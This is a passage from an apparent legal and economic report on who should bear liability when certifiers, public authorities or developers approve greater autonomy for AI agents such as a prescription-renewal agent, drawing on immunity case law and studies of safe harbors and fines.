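A certifier earns a fee for a few weeks of work, while the developer earns money from every renewal. In 1993 a US appeals court rejected a shipowner's $264 million claim against the American Bureau of Shipping. The Bureau's fee had been $85,000, and the court took the gap between the two sums as strong evidence that the parties had not meant the Bureau to cover such losses. But the shipowner was the Bureau's own customer and was responsible for keeping its ship seaworthy, whereas an injured patient never agreed to the certifier's fee.

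The certifier can cover isolated injuries by raising its fees. If it charges $50,000 and one job in 100 leads to a $1 million award, it needs to add $10,000 to each fee. The objection is much stronger when one fault hurts many people, as a software fault can. If the same missed interaction injured 50 patients in different clinics, the certifier could owe $50 million, or 1,000 times its fee. If all 13,456 women in the Aix case received the average award of the first 13, TÜV would owe them about €223 million. A cap on what a certifier owes for any one system, combined with compulsory insurance, would answer this objection better than excusing carelessness altogether.

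Under joint and several liability, a certifier with a small share of the fault could also have to pay a bankrupt developer's share of the damages. A legislature worried about small certifiers could limit their liability to their own share.

#### Certifiers may leave

A few large judgments could drive auditors out of the young market for AI auditing. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and other groups representing developers called that market "virtually non-existent" in a letter opposing AB 1405. But they also asked for a framework that would expose auditors to legal consequences for misconduct and negligence, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which quoted the letter in July 2026. The groups may have been thinking more of professional discipline, or of claims by companies that hire auditors, than of claims by injured strangers, but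 they still wanted careless auditors to face consequences.

Despite this risk, Underwriters Laboratories has kept testing products for more than half a century since the fire extinguisher case, and TÜV Rheinland is still in business. But both are large and well established, so they are a poor guide to what a 12-person AI testing company would do. Such a company might refuse to certify agents that prescribe drugs and certify only those that schedule appointments. That would be a loss if it left the riskiest systems without competent testers.

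#### They see only what they are shown

TÜV had the excuse that PIP set out to deceive it, and the EU court's test allows for this. A certifier doesn't have to suspect every client of a crime, but it cannot ignore evidence that something is wrong.

In the hidden-fault case, the certifier should owe no damages if the developer concealed its failed trials well. But suppose the developer sent the results of trials 1 to 40 and 61 to 100, and the certifier never asked about the missing 20. The gap in the trial numbers would be the equivalent of PIP's gel purchases. A competent tester would have asked for the missing results and refused the certificate until they arrived.

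## The view that the approving authority should answer

The patient in the clinic example could also try to sue the state, which approved the list of drugs that the agent may renew alone. Some people think the state should pay at least part of the $1 million, because without its approval a doctor would still have had to sign the renewal. Public bodies rarely have to pay in such cases, because American, English and European law give them strong protection when they approve something through poor judgment. They have much less protection when officials ignore a fixed rule.

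### Why the authority might owe something

The authority made the risk lawful, and often nobody else could refuse it. A patient may be able to insist on a human doctor, but a pedestrian cannot choose to share the road only with human drivers, because the authority makes that choice for everyone.

An authority that doesn't have to pay for injuries may also approve carelessly. Officials get credit for new jobs and shorter waits when they announce an approval, while any injury happens months later to someone else. If the state had to pay for injuries, it would have a reason to review requests more carefully before approving them. It can also spread the loss among its residents. Utah has about 3.5 million, so a $1 million award would cost each of them less than 30 cents.

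The argument that liability discourages carelessness is weaker for US federal agencies, because the Treasury pays most court awards against them from a central fund rather than from their own budgets. Making a federal agency liable would therefore do more to compensate patients than to change how officials behave.

### Why the law usually protects it

The objection to letting juries reconsider an approved product also applies to making the state pay. A judge who holds the state liable for a missed interaction partly overrules the state's decision that delays harm more patients than missed interactions do. Supporters of immunity say voters should judge such choices at elections.

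Taxpayers would also pay for a risk that the developer profits from. Under joint and several liability, the state could have to pay a bankrupt developer's share of the damages. A developer's promise to cover claims against the state, like Doctronic's, would then be worth little.

Officials might also become too cautious. Patients who suffer while waiting for a doctor's signature are unlikely to sue the official who refused to approve the agent, so holding officials liable only for approvals would push them toward refusing. A later section covers the evidence on whether regulators behave this way.

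### The federal rule in the United States

A government in the United States is immune from damages claims unless it agrees to let people sue. Congress agreed to this for many federal torts in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946. Under the Act, the federal government is liable for its employees' carelessness at work if a private person would be liable under the law of the state where it happened. A judge decides the case without a jury, and the government never owes punitive damages. The government is also not strictly liable, so Weil's proposal to treat advanced AI like blasting with explosives would not help a patient who sued a federal agency.

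The Act has an exception for "discretionary functions", which are decisions that the law leaves to an official's judgment. The exception applies "whether or not the discretion involved be abused", so even a very bad decision can be protected.

#### Spot checks on aircraft

In 1973 a fire broke out in a rear lavatory of a Boeing 707 bound for Paris, and 124 of the 135 people on board died. The airline, Varig, and the passengers' families said that the government had carelessly certified the design in 1958, because the lavatory's waste bin did not meet the rule on containing fires. In a companion case, an air taxi caught fire and crashed, killing four people. The FAA had approved the installation of a gasoline-burning cabin heater in that aircraft, and the trial court found that the installation broke the agency's own rules. The air taxi case is closer to an authorized increase in an AI system's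 autonomy, because the FAA had approved a change to an aircraft it had already certified.

In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected both sets of claims. The FAA had fewer than 400 engineers for this work, and one manufacturer estimated that a new wide-body aircraft involved about 300,000 drawings and design changes. The agency therefore left the testing to manufacturers and spot-checked the results. Nothing in the record showed that any inspector had looked at the bin or the heater. The Court wrote that the FAA's duty was to promote air safety, "not to insure it". It held that deciding how much to check with limited staff was a policy choice, and that inspectors who chose what to skip were exercising the discretion the agency had given them.

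An agency can therefore be immune from a lawsuit because it chose not to inspect. Rice (1985) complained in *United States v. Varig* that the decision had further confused the law on careless inspections. Cass (1987), in a study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on agency procedure, found that the Court's earlier tests had also been too vague to make results predictable.

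#### A polio vaccine without the required data

The Court clarified the rule in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988). Kevan Berkovitz was two months old when he swallowed a dose of Orimune, an oral polio vaccine, in May 1979. Within a month he had severe polio, which left him almost completely paralyzed. His family settled with the manufacturer and then sued the government, alleging that officials had licensed the vaccine without first receiving the required safety data and had later released a batch they knew did not meet the standards.

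The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States* argued that the exception protected the government's licensing of vaccines. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously refused to protect everything regulators do, and set out a two-step test. A court first asks whether a statute, regulation or policy specified exactly what the official had to do. If so, the exception does not apply. If the official had a choice, the court then asks whether it was the kind of choice that involves public policy, such as how to balance safety against cost.

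Officials had no power to license the vaccine before they had the manufacturer's test data, so the family could sue over their failure to get it first. The claim about the batch was different because the regulations let the agency decide how to check batches. But the family said the agency had adopted a policy of testing every batch and blocking any that failed, which would have removed its officials' discretion.

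The Court decided only that the case could continue, since nobody had yet proved these allegations. But in 1993 a federal appeals court upheld awards against the government in other cases of polio caused by Orimune, because officials had broken the rules on testing the vaccine.

The test in these cases is roughly whether the official exercised judgment or broke a fixed rule. LSU Law's *Ministerial Tasks* gives the example of a health department checklist, which leaves the person following it nothing to decide. The second step favors the government. In *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), the Supreme Court held that when the rules allow discretion, courts should presume that the official used it for policy reasons. The government does not have to prove that the official actually thought about policy. The exception also covers decisions about a single product. In *Holbrook v. United States* (2012),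 a federal appeals court applied it to an FAA inspector's certification of one aircraft. Families of the 737 MAX passengers would have faced the same obstacle if they had sued over the FAA's judgment.

### Applying the test to an AI agent

Suppose the FDA regulates the clinic's agent, and a regulation forbids the FDA to approve unsupervised renewals until it has received the developer's report on 2,000 interaction tests. An official with a backlog approves the increase in autonomy after the developer promises to send the report the next week. As in *Berkovitz*, the official had no discretion to do that, so the discretionary function exception does not block the patient's claim.

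The patient still has to prove the rest of the case, and causation could be the hardest part. In the missed-fault variant, none of the 2,000 tests included this pair of drugs, so the report would not have revealed the fault even if the official had waited for it. The patient would probably lose. The patient has a stronger case in the hidden-fault variant if the report had to include the failed trials, because the developer would then have had to disclose them or lie. If the developer would have lied well enough to deceive the official, waiting for the report would again have made no difference.

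Now suppose the official receives a complete report showing that the agent caught 97 percent of dangerous combinations, and no rule sets a pass mark. The official wrongly decides that 97 percent is good enough, given how many patients suffer while they wait for a doctor. The exception protects that decision even if most pharmacologists would have called it reckless.

A fixed pass mark could change the result. If the regulation required 99 percent, the agent would have had to catch 1,980 of the 2,000 combinations. An official who misread the total and approved an agent that caught only 1,940 would have made an arithmetical mistake. The Court in *Berkovitz* left open whether the government is protected when officials have all the data but wrongly find that a product meets the standard. It said the answer depends on whether that finding involves policy judgment. Counting correct answers does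 not seem to, so the patient would have a good argument that the government is not protected.

This legal test gives agencies a reason to keep their rules vague, although precise rules would protect patients better. An agency that promises to require 2,000 tests exposes itself to claims it would avoid by promising only to "consider appropriate evidence". A legislature could prevent this by putting the required tests and the pass mark in the statute.

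### California's immunity for permits

The federal Act does not cover state and local authorities, which have their own immunity laws. Under section 818.4 of the California Government Code, a public body is not liable for an injury caused by granting, refusing, suspending or revoking a permit, license or similar approval that the law authorizes it to decide on. Refusals get the same protection as approvals, so the law gives officials no reason to prefer one over the other. The Code protects individual public employees in almost the same words.

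In *Morris v. County of Marin* (1977), the California Supreme Court held that the immunity covers only discretionary decisions, although its wording looks absolute. State law required the county to get proof that a builder had insurance for injured workers before issuing a building permit, but the county issued one without that proof. An injured worker whose employer had no insurance sued the county. Because getting the proof was a mandatory duty, the immunity did not protect the county. Justice Clark objected in a separate opinion that the legislature had meant to protect officials who issue a permit by mistake, whether or not they had any discretion.

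A California appeals court held in *Elson v. Public Utilities Commission* that section 818.4 did not give the commission immunity and that it could be liable. But the commission's later vote, in 2023, to let Cruise charge for rides throughout San Francisco was a judgment about benefits and risks, so the immunity would very probably have covered it.

Utah also keeps immunity for permits and approvals. If officials moved a group of drugs in the Doctronic pilot to the second phase after 180 prescriptions instead of the required 250, an injured patient would argue that the officials had broken a fixed rule. But the requirement comes from the terms of a pilot program rather than a statute, so a Utah court might well decide that officials could change it.

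### The claims after the Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The backup driver had been looking down. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter in less than two weeks. They then claimed $10 million from the city and $10 million from the state.

The claim against Tempe concerned a paved path across the road's median, which the family said encouraged people to cross there, according to Digital Trends' *Arizona city slammed with $10M lawsuit over fatal Uber autonomous car accident*. The city later replaced the path with plants and loose stone.

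The claim against the state bears much more directly on approved increases in autonomy. Governor Doug Ducey had signed an executive order in 2015 to encourage the testing of self-driving cars and had publicly invited Uber to Arizona. The family said he had issued the order without adequately investigating the safety of Uber's cars, and that state oversight afterward was "wholly insufficient", according to Phoenix New Times' *$10M Claim Blames Ducey, State for Uber Self-Driving Crash That Killed Woman*. They sued the city and the state on the first anniversary of the death, as KTAR's *Family of woman hit, killed by self-driving Uber sues Tempe, state* reports. No payment by either one, or judgment against either, is publicly known.

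The claim against the state had serious weaknesses. Arizona had chosen to ask companies for very little, so the family could not point to a faulty examination of Uber's car or a required report that officials had failed to collect. Two weeks before the crash, Ducey ordered companies to register cars that had no backup driver, but Voice Media Group, which publishes Phoenix New Times, reported that test cars with a driver needed to follow only ordinary traffic law. The family was challenging the decision to have light rules, and Arizona gives public bodies absolute immunity for decisions on fundamental policy. For lesser decisions about permits, it generally requires proof of gross negligence or intent.

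The family's notice of claim against the state may also have been late. Arizona requires notice within 180 days of when the claimant knew, or should have known, the cause of the harm, and the family reportedly filed 184 days after the death. The family could have argued that it learned of the state's role only later, but claimants can easily miss such a deadline while they are still trying to understand how a regulator works.

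The case shows why immunity for policy choices troubles people. In *The Wild, Wild West*, DeArman criticizes Arizona for inviting the technology without much thought about its dangers, and proposes a task force with legal power to regulate testing. If Arizona had followed that advice and set mandatory checks, a later victim would have had a stronger claim whenever officials skipped one. Because the state required almost nothing, the family had almost no grounds to sue it.

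### English law on aircraft and boats

In *Philcox v Civil Aviation Authority* (1995), the owner of a light aircraft that crashed sued the public authority that had certified it as airworthy. The English Court of Appeal held that the authority owed him no duty, because keeping the aircraft safe was his own responsibility and the inspection existed to protect the public from owners who neglected that responsibility.

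In *Reeman v Department of Transport* (1997), the buyers of a fishing boat had relied on a government safety certificate. The surveyor had misjudged the boat's stability, and the boat was nearly worthless once this was discovered. The Court of Appeal held that the department owed the buyers no duty, because the certificate was meant to keep people safe at sea, not to protect anyone's investment.

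The clinic's patient has a better argument than either of them, since the approval was supposed to protect patients from physical harm. The patient is more like the passenger in *Perrett v Collins*, who could sue the private inspector of a kit-built aircraft. But under more recent UK Supreme Court decisions, a public body is not usually liable just for failing to protect someone from a danger that others created, though it can be liable if it made things worse. The patient would argue that the authority made things worse by allowing the clinic to remove the doctor. The authority would reply that it only lifted a ban, and that the clinic decided what to do next.

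Canadian courts have been willing to hold a regulator liable when the facts against it are strong. In *Swanson v. Canada* (1991), the Federal Court of Appeal held the government partly liable for a fatal crash because aviation officials knew that a small airline was flying dangerously and did too little to stop it. A state that kept an AI agent approved after repeated reports of missed interactions would be in a similar position.

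### EU law

The European Court of Justice held in *Francovich* (1991) that a member state can owe compensation for breaking EU law. Italy had not set up the protection that a directive required for workers whose employers became insolvent, and workers had lost their wages. In later cases, the court settled on three conditions for compensation: the rule must be intended to give rights to individuals, the breach must be sufficiently serious, and the breach must have directly caused the loss.

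Most of the claim in *Peter Paul* (2004) failed on the first condition. Savers had lost their deposits when a small German bank collapsed. Germany had been late in introducing the deposit insurance that an EU directive required, so a German court ordered it to pay them the €20,000 the insurance would have covered. The savers also claimed the rest of their losses, arguing that the banking regulator had supervised the bank badly. The European court held that EU rules on bank supervision did not give savers a right to compensation for poor supervision. Germany could therefore keep its law that the regulator acts only in the public interest.

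If a member state is late in adopting the new Product Liability Directive and a patient loses money as a result, the claim resembles *Francovich*. A claim that a regulator misjudged an AI agent looks more like the part of *Peter Paul* that failed. It failed even though the banking rules were partly meant to protect savers, so the patient may not succeed by arguing that the AI Act is meant to protect health and safety. Under the AI Act, a company that tests a system in an official trial, known as a regulatory sandbox, remains liable to injured outsiders under the ordinary rules, even though an authority supervises the trial.

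### Holding an authority to account without damages

A court can cancel an approval without awarding anyone money. In judicial review, a judge asks whether the authority followed the law and acted rationally, and can order it to decide again. This works well where officials approved an agent without the required report, because the missing step is easy to prove and the court does not need to know whether the agent is safe. Judicial review can also happen before anyone is hurt. But somebody with a sufficient interest has to notice the problem and bring the case, often within a short time limit, and a patient injured later receives no compensation from it.

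A public inquiry can examine judgments that a court hearing a damages claim may not review. In November 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate, concluded that Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing had contributed to Herzberg's death. Her family alleged nearly the same thing. But federal law bars anyone from using the board's accident reports as evidence in a damages suit.

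Officials can also lose their jobs, and an agency can lose its powers. In 2010, after an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, the head of the agency that oversaw offshore drilling resigned under pressure. The Interior Department then split the agency up, partly because it both collected money from oil companies and policed their safety. These penalties usually follow disasters that attract national attention, so an official would probably not lose a job over a single missed drug interaction.

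Political consequences are unreliable too. Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days after Herzberg died (NPR, 2018), and Arizona's voters re-elected him in November 2018.

### When the state lets a private body decide

If the state lets a private certifier choose the drugs, an injured patient may have no public body to sue. The decision to delegate is normally a policy choice, so immunity covers it. The Federal Tort Claims Act also applies only to harm caused by the government's own employees, not by contractors. In 1989 a federal appeals court held that a private inspector who did certification work for the FAA was not a government employee, so the government was not liable for his alleged mistakes.

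The patient may gain a private defendant in exchange. California's permit immunity protects public bodies and public employees, and an IVO designated under SB 813 is neither, so an IVO that tested an agent carelessly could face an ordinary negligence claim. It might argue that it only followed the government's instructions, a defense that sometimes protects contractors, but that defense would be weak if the IVO chose the tests itself. The larger problem is that a small testing company may be unable to pay $1 million, which a state can always pay. A state that delegates approvals should therefore either require insurance or agree to cover the company's mistakes.

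Delegation also leaves the state with the duty to decide who may certify and when to take that power away, as the FAA did in November 2019 when it stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft. If California's rules require proof of an IVO's independence before the state designates it, a patient could sue over a designation made without that proof. If the rules only require officials to consider independence, the permit immunity will probably defeat the claim.

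## Does protection from liability reduce care?

The companies that build and use an approved agent usually have reason to fear a lawsuit, while most approving authorities have little. Compliance defenses and safe harbors would reduce the companies' fear, and opponents say the companies would then take less care. In its analysis of SB 813, the California Senate Judiciary Committee treated this as almost obvious, writing that immunity discourages careful planning. Supporters of protection reply that a company already had to be careful to get the approval.

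In economic theory, a safe harbor reduces care if companies would otherwise do more than the official standard requires, but makes little difference if the standard already requires every precaution worth taking. There is little evidence from real companies, and the most careful study measures the behavior of users who lost the right to sue, not of the manufacturers that gained protection.

### When liability works better than regulation

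Liability makes a company pay after it has hurt someone, while regulation tells it beforehand what to do. The Harvard economist Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares the two on four considerations:

- Knowledge. If companies understand their own risks better than the regulator does, liability lets them choose the right precautions. If the regulator knows more, it can require precautions that the companies would have missed.
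- Ability to pay. A company that could never pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it.
- The chance of a lawsuit. Companies also take too little care if injured people are unlikely to sue, for example because they cannot trace the injury to its source.
- Administrative cost. Courts cost money only when someone has been hurt, but a regulator has to check companies that never hurt anyone.

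These considerations conflict in the case of the clinic's prescription agent. The developer knows most about how its agent fails, which favors liability. But two other facts favor regulation. A patient who falls ill may never learn that two medicines interacted, or that software renewed one of them, and a startup could not pay for a fault that injured 50 people.

Shavell (1983) models the argument mathematically in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. Each company in the model decides how much to spend on care, and some could do more harm than others. The regulator cannot tell which is which, so it sets one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous. Liability makes the more dangerous companies spend more, but they still spend too little if they might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay the full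 damages. The best policy often combines a standard, which makes the least careful companies spend more, with liability, which makes the most dangerous ones spend more than the standard requires.

In Shavell's numerical example, companies could each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. With regulation alone, the best standard requires every company to spend $86.12 on care. If companies are also liable, each has $80,000 in assets, and injured people sue 90 percent of the time, the best standard falls to $70, because most companies will spend more than that anyway. If each company has only $60,000 and injured people sue half the time, liability adds nothing to regulation, because the threat of damages is too weak to make any company spend more than $86.12.

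A complete safe harbor leaves regulation without liability. In the model, a standard that is high enough when combined with liability is too low on its own. In the first version of the example, a legislature that granted immunity would have to raise the required spending by 23 percent, from $70 to $86.12, and would still get a worse result than with both regulation and liability. A safe harbor for meeting the minimum standards in today's approvals of AI agents would remove the threat of liability that made a low standard acceptable.

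The model assumes that courts measure harm correctly. Supporters of safe harbors often dispute that assumption, and the next example shows why it matters.

### Would a developer pay for extra monitoring?

Suppose a fault in the prescription agent would injure ten patients and cost each of them $1 million, or $10 million in total. The agent meets every official requirement, but there is still a 4 percent chance of this happening in a given year. The developer could cut that chance to 1 percent by paying pharmacists $150,000 a year to check a sample of renewals and correct faults early.

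The monitoring is worth buying because it costs $150,000 and reduces the average harm from $400,000 a year (4 percent of $10 million) to $100,000. Whether the developer buys it depends on how much of that $300,000 reduction the developer would otherwise have to pay for.

| The developer's position | Damages it avoids, on average, by monitoring | Does it monitor? |
|---|---|---|
| Liable for all harm, and able to pay | $300,000 | Yes |
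| Liable for all harm, with $3 million in assets | $90,000 | No |
| Protected by a complete safe harbor | $0 | No |
| Protected only if it monitors, and able to pay | $400,000 | Yes |
| Protected only if it monitors, with $3 million in assets | $120,000 | No |

The company with $3 million cannot lose more than $3 million, so cutting the risk by three percentage points saves it only $90,000. A complete safe harbor would not make this company less careful, because the company would skip the monitoring anyway. It needs at least $5 million in assets before liability alone makes monitoring worthwhile. A low chance of being sued also weakens the incentive to monitor, and even a rich developer would skip the monitoring if injured patients recovered their losses less than half the time.

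The fourth and fifth rows of the table support the better-designed safe harbors. If a developer can earn protection only by monitoring, then monitoring lets it avoid the whole $400,000 in average damages, a stronger incentive than ordinary liability provides. Companies with between $3.75 million and $5 million in assets would monitor to earn the protection but not to avoid ordinary liability. This works only if whoever writes the conditions knows that monitoring is the precaution that matters.

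#### If the standard already requires the monitoring

If the approval requires monitoring and the authority enforces that rule, both companies monitor and the chance of harm is 1 percent whether or not anyone can sue. A safe harbor then doesn't reduce monitoring, but it could still discourage further useful precautions. Suppose better warnings to pharmacists would cost $20,000 and cut the chance of harm from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. They would prevent $50,000 of harm on average, but a fully protected developer would have no financial reason to pay for them.

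#### If courts find fault too easily

Now suppose the law requires proof of negligence, and the developer monitors as a reasonable company should. It could pay doctors another $90,000 to review some low-risk renewals, which would cut the chance of harm from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The review would prevent only $50,000 of harm on average, less than its price. But if juries would wrongly find the developer negligent for skipping it, the developer would face average damages of $100,000 without the review and none with it. The developer would therefore buy the review, and patients or their insurers would pay for it through higher prices.

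A safe harbor would prevent this waste. Strict liability would too, if courts assess damages correctly, because the developer would pay for injuries whether or not it was at fault, and the review would save it only $50,000. Mistakes about fault are therefore a reason to protect companies from negligence claims, but not from every claim.

There is good evidence that doctors take wasteful precautions. Kessler and McClellan, in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996), studied elderly patients with serious heart disease. In states that limited malpractice liability, hospital spending on these patients fell by 5 to 9 percent, with no substantial rise in deaths or complications. The finding is more relevant to the clinic than to the developer, because doctors who order fewer tests still see the patient, while a developer that cuts its monitoring may not learn that anyone was hurt.

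### Small aircraft

In 1994 Congress barred most product liability claims against manufacturers over small aircraft more than 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2008) used that cutoff in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* to study how people behave when they can no longer sue. "Moral hazard" means taking less care because someone else will bear the loss. A manufacturer can hardly redesign an aircraft it sold 18 years ago, so the cutoff changed the owner's right to sue without changing the manufacturer's precautions.

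The researchers followed a sample of 20,000 federally registered aircraft from 1982 to 2003. Once an aircraft's owner could no longer sue, its annual chance of an accident fell by about 11 percent, from a base of roughly 0.7 percent. A second test covered only the period after the law passed, when more aircraft were turning 18 each year, and gave almost the same result. The effect disappeared when the researchers reran the analysis as if Congress had acted in 1987. A narrower comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old aircraft suggested a fall of about 15 percent but was too imprecise to rule out chance. The main effect is 13.6 percent in the version published in 2012, according to Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution blog post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

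Owners and pilots seem to have become more careful. They retired more old aircraft and flew much less at night. More of them wore seat belts, filed flight plans and had their aircraft inspected every year. It is less clear which accidents they avoided. The working paper found a decline only in minor accidents, and Helland and Tabarrok doubted it because it was so large. The blog post reports that serious accidents without mechanical failure also fell.

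The study is good evidence that people take more care when they bear the loss. It cannot show that protected manufacturers stay careful, because the manufacturers had almost nothing left to decide about these aircraft. An AI developer keeps making decisions after approval, so if a legislature protected it from liability, the developer might monitor the agent less while the clinic supervised it more closely. Helland and Tabarrok expect this in the ordinary case, where both sides can still adjust, but their model does not predict whether accidents would rise or fall.

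The effect on care also depends on who would bear the loss. A pilot can decide not to fly at night, and a clinic that remained liable could similarly continue to require a doctor's signature for patients who see several specialists. But if the law protected both the developer and the clinic, as the first AI draft of SB 813 did, the loss would fall on a patient who can do little beyond listing every medicine on a form. Helland and Tabarrok also caution that aviation is heavily regulated and that owners have plenty of safety information, so users of other products might not respond the same way.

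Liability can also make people less safe by keeping old products in use. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) reports that liability expenses in the small-aircraft industry rose by 775 percent between 1976 and 1986. It concludes that this cut sales of new aircraft by 90 percent and left pilots flying older ones, which raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000. Recession and high interest rates also hurt sales then, so liability was probably not the only cause of the fall. Unlike an aircraft manufacturer, an AI developer can replace an old version everywhere overnight, but the same problem would arise if fear of lawsuits led the developer to hold back a safer version.

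### Medical implants and devices

Vitek, a manufacturer of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after many of its implants failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a small amount of Teflon for each implant, and other plastics suppliers began to fear similar claims. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation*, studied how this sudden increase in suppliers' risk affected innovation by comparing changes in implants with changes in technologies that the lawsuits did not affect. Innovation in implants fell sharply, but the suppliers' patenting of plastics did not fall significantly.

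The closest AI equivalent to DuPont is a company that develops a general-purpose model and sells access to thousands of businesses. If it could be sued over one prescription agent, it might forbid medical uses, as some suppliers refused to sell plastics for implants. The study therefore supports protecting suppliers of general components, as Congress did for suppliers of implant materials in 1998, more than protecting the company that sells the finished agent. The comparison is imperfect even for suppliers, because an update to the model can change how the agent treats patients, while DuPont's plastic stayed the same after a surgeon implanted it.

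Galasso and Luo (2026), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, combined lawsuit and new-product records for leading medical device companies. Sued companies introduced fewer new products after the lawsuits, as did other companies selling the same category of device. The decline did not spread to other categories, and Galasso and Luo found no slowdown in patenting. On this evidence, a lawsuit over one prescription agent might delay rival prescription agents without delaying scheduling agents.

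Neither study measures care. A fall in new devices may mean that patients lost useful treatments, or that companies abandoned some devices that would have hurt people. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know which products the companies dropped and how dangerous they were. Counting new products would also miss many changes to AI systems, because a developer can raise an agent's autonomy limit by updating an existing product.

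### Vaccines and drugs

Philipson, Sun and Goldman make the economic case for protecting approved products from liability in *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* (2009). They argue that if the FDA already requires more safety than the threat of lawsuits would lead companies to provide, liability raises prices without making products safer. Their evidence comes from a federal program that began in 1988 to compensate people injured by certain vaccines and sharply reduced the manufacturers' exposure to lawsuits. They report lower prices and no sign that vaccines became less safe.

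That is some evidence in favor of protection, but serious vaccine injuries are so rare that a small increase could easily go unnoticed. Vaccines also change little after approval, and federal rules allow officials to check individual batches before release. Usually nobody outside the company checks each new version of an AI agent, so the argument applies best to the version that the authority examined.

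For almost three decades, a Michigan statute barred patients in the state from bringing most claims over FDA-approved drugs. No study is widely known to have isolated the statute's effect on drug safety, and such a study would probably find little even if liability matters a great deal. Drug companies sell the same pill in every state, and Michigan has only about 3 percent of the country's population, so the statute barely reduced a company's total liability.

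A single state's safe harbor for AI would have a similarly weak effect on a developer that sells the same agent in 50 states. But unlike a drug company, a developer can adjust its product for one state by changing settings, for example to raise the agent's autonomy limit there. The safe harbor would also have its full effect on a local clinic, because all the clinic's patients are in the state that protects it.

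### Can fines replace damages?

A legislature could protect approved companies from lawsuits and fine the careless ones instead. In some cases, a fine would work better than damages. Suppose the authority requires the $150,000 of monitoring, inspects one developer in five each year, and imposes a $1 million fine on any developer that has skipped it. A developer that skips the monitoring would then pay an average of $200,000 a year in fines to save $150,000, so even the company with $3 million in assets would monitor. The fine can be much smaller than the harm because the authority can impose it before anyone is hurt.

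This works only if the authority knows which precaution to require. Otherwise, it can fine a company only after the injury, and the fine must be far larger. A $1 million fine, the maximum for a first violation under Illinois's new AI law, would give the developer only a $30,000 incentive to monitor. The fine would have to be at least $5 million to make monitoring worthwhile, even if the authority always imposed it.

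Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, give reasons to doubt that regulators would impose such fines. The Microsoft-funded paper covers British rules on personal data and financial services, British and EU rules on online content, and the EU AI Act. It does not compare fines with damages, but it finds that even rules that look absolute become milder in practice. Under data protection law, for example, a company is in breach if it fails to achieve the required result, whatever the reason, but if it followed the regulator's guidance, it may only have to fix the problem for the future. Regulators also find it hard to justify a heavy fine for an isolated mistake, because no system of internal controls can prevent every mistake.

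The missed fault in the clinic example is such a mistake. If meeting the standard protected the developer from the patient's lawsuit, the regulator would probably be lenient for the same reason. No one would then penalize the developer for a gap in the official tests, even if it could have closed the gap cheaply.

Reed and colleagues also doubt that regulators know enough about the risks of autonomous AI to prescribe how companies should manage them. They suggest that the expertise may be mainly inside the large AI providers, and that the law might require those companies to do some of the analysis. A company that funds such research has an interest in that suggestion. But if the doubt is justified, it is a strong argument for keeping damages, because according to Shavell, liability works best when companies know more than the regulator.

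Fines can also discourage monitoring. Good monitoring produces records that a regulator can use against the company, while a company that barely monitors can plausibly say it did not know about a problem. Reed and colleagues conclude that companies "will naturally prefer ignorance". Negligence claims can have the same effect, since a clinic that logs two warning calls from pharmacists creates evidence for the patient's lawyer. Strict liability largely avoids this problem because the company pays whether or not it knew. A regulator could also reduce the problem by requiring the logs, fining companies that do not keep them, and lowering fines for companies that promptly report their own faults.

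Fines can therefore replace much of the deterrent effect of damages when the authority can specify a precaution and check that it was taken. They are a poor substitute when only the developer knows what would make the agent safer. Fines also leave the injured patient without compensation unless the legislature provides it another way.

### What finding would settle the disagreement

Researchers would need to compare how careful companies are before and after their liability changes, while the companies still control an approved product and the official standard stays the same. *Riegel v. Medtronic* offers one opportunity, because the 2008 ruling protected manufacturers of devices with premarket approval but not manufacturers of devices with only 510(k) clearance. A study could measure how quickly each group corrected dangerous faults before and after the ruling. The ruling's effect would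 be somewhat hard to isolate because many lower courts had already been rejecting claims over devices with premarket approval.

A randomized pilot of safe harbors for AI developers could give a clearer answer. A state could certify the prescription agents of 20 developers under the same standard and choose ten developers by lot to receive a safe harbor a year before the others. Researchers would record how much monitoring each developer did beyond the requirements, how long it took to correct a reported fault, and how many patients were seriously injured. If the protected developers monitored as much and corrected faults as quickly as the others, opponents of safe harbors would lose their main argument about care. If the protected developers took 30 days to correct a fault and the others took ten, supporters would have to explain why patients should accept the delay. The state would have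 to compensate patients who lost a claim because of the lottery.

Injury counts alone would take a long time to show whether protection from liability reduces care. In the earlier example, an agent that renewed prescriptions on its own seriously injured five patients per 100,000 renewals. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase to six, researchers would need about 8.6 million renewals in each group, which is a year of renewals from more than 170 clinics that each handle 50,000 a year. Data on monitoring and correction times would show a difference much sooner.

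A simpler survey could narrow the disagreement before any such trial. If developers who are fully liable today rarely do more than an official standard requires, a safe harbor could do little to reduce their care. If many of them pay for monitoring that nobody requires, supporters of protection would need to explain why those developers would keep paying for it once they were protected.

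## How liability affects willingness to approve an increase

Even a careful developer needs a certifier or an authority to approve an increase. An approver has a reason to refuse if it must pay for every injury, but little reason to look closely at what it approves if it never has to pay.

### The two errors

An approver can err by allowing an increase that is harmful on balance or by refusing one that would have been beneficial, but people usually notice a wrong approval much more easily. If the state lets the clinic's agent work alone and the agent misses a drug interaction, the injured patient has a prescription record as evidence and probably a lawyer. If the state refuses and someone has a stroke after running out of blood pressure pills, the family will probably blame the illness or the clinic, and hardly anyone will connect the stroke with an application that officials turned down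 a year before.

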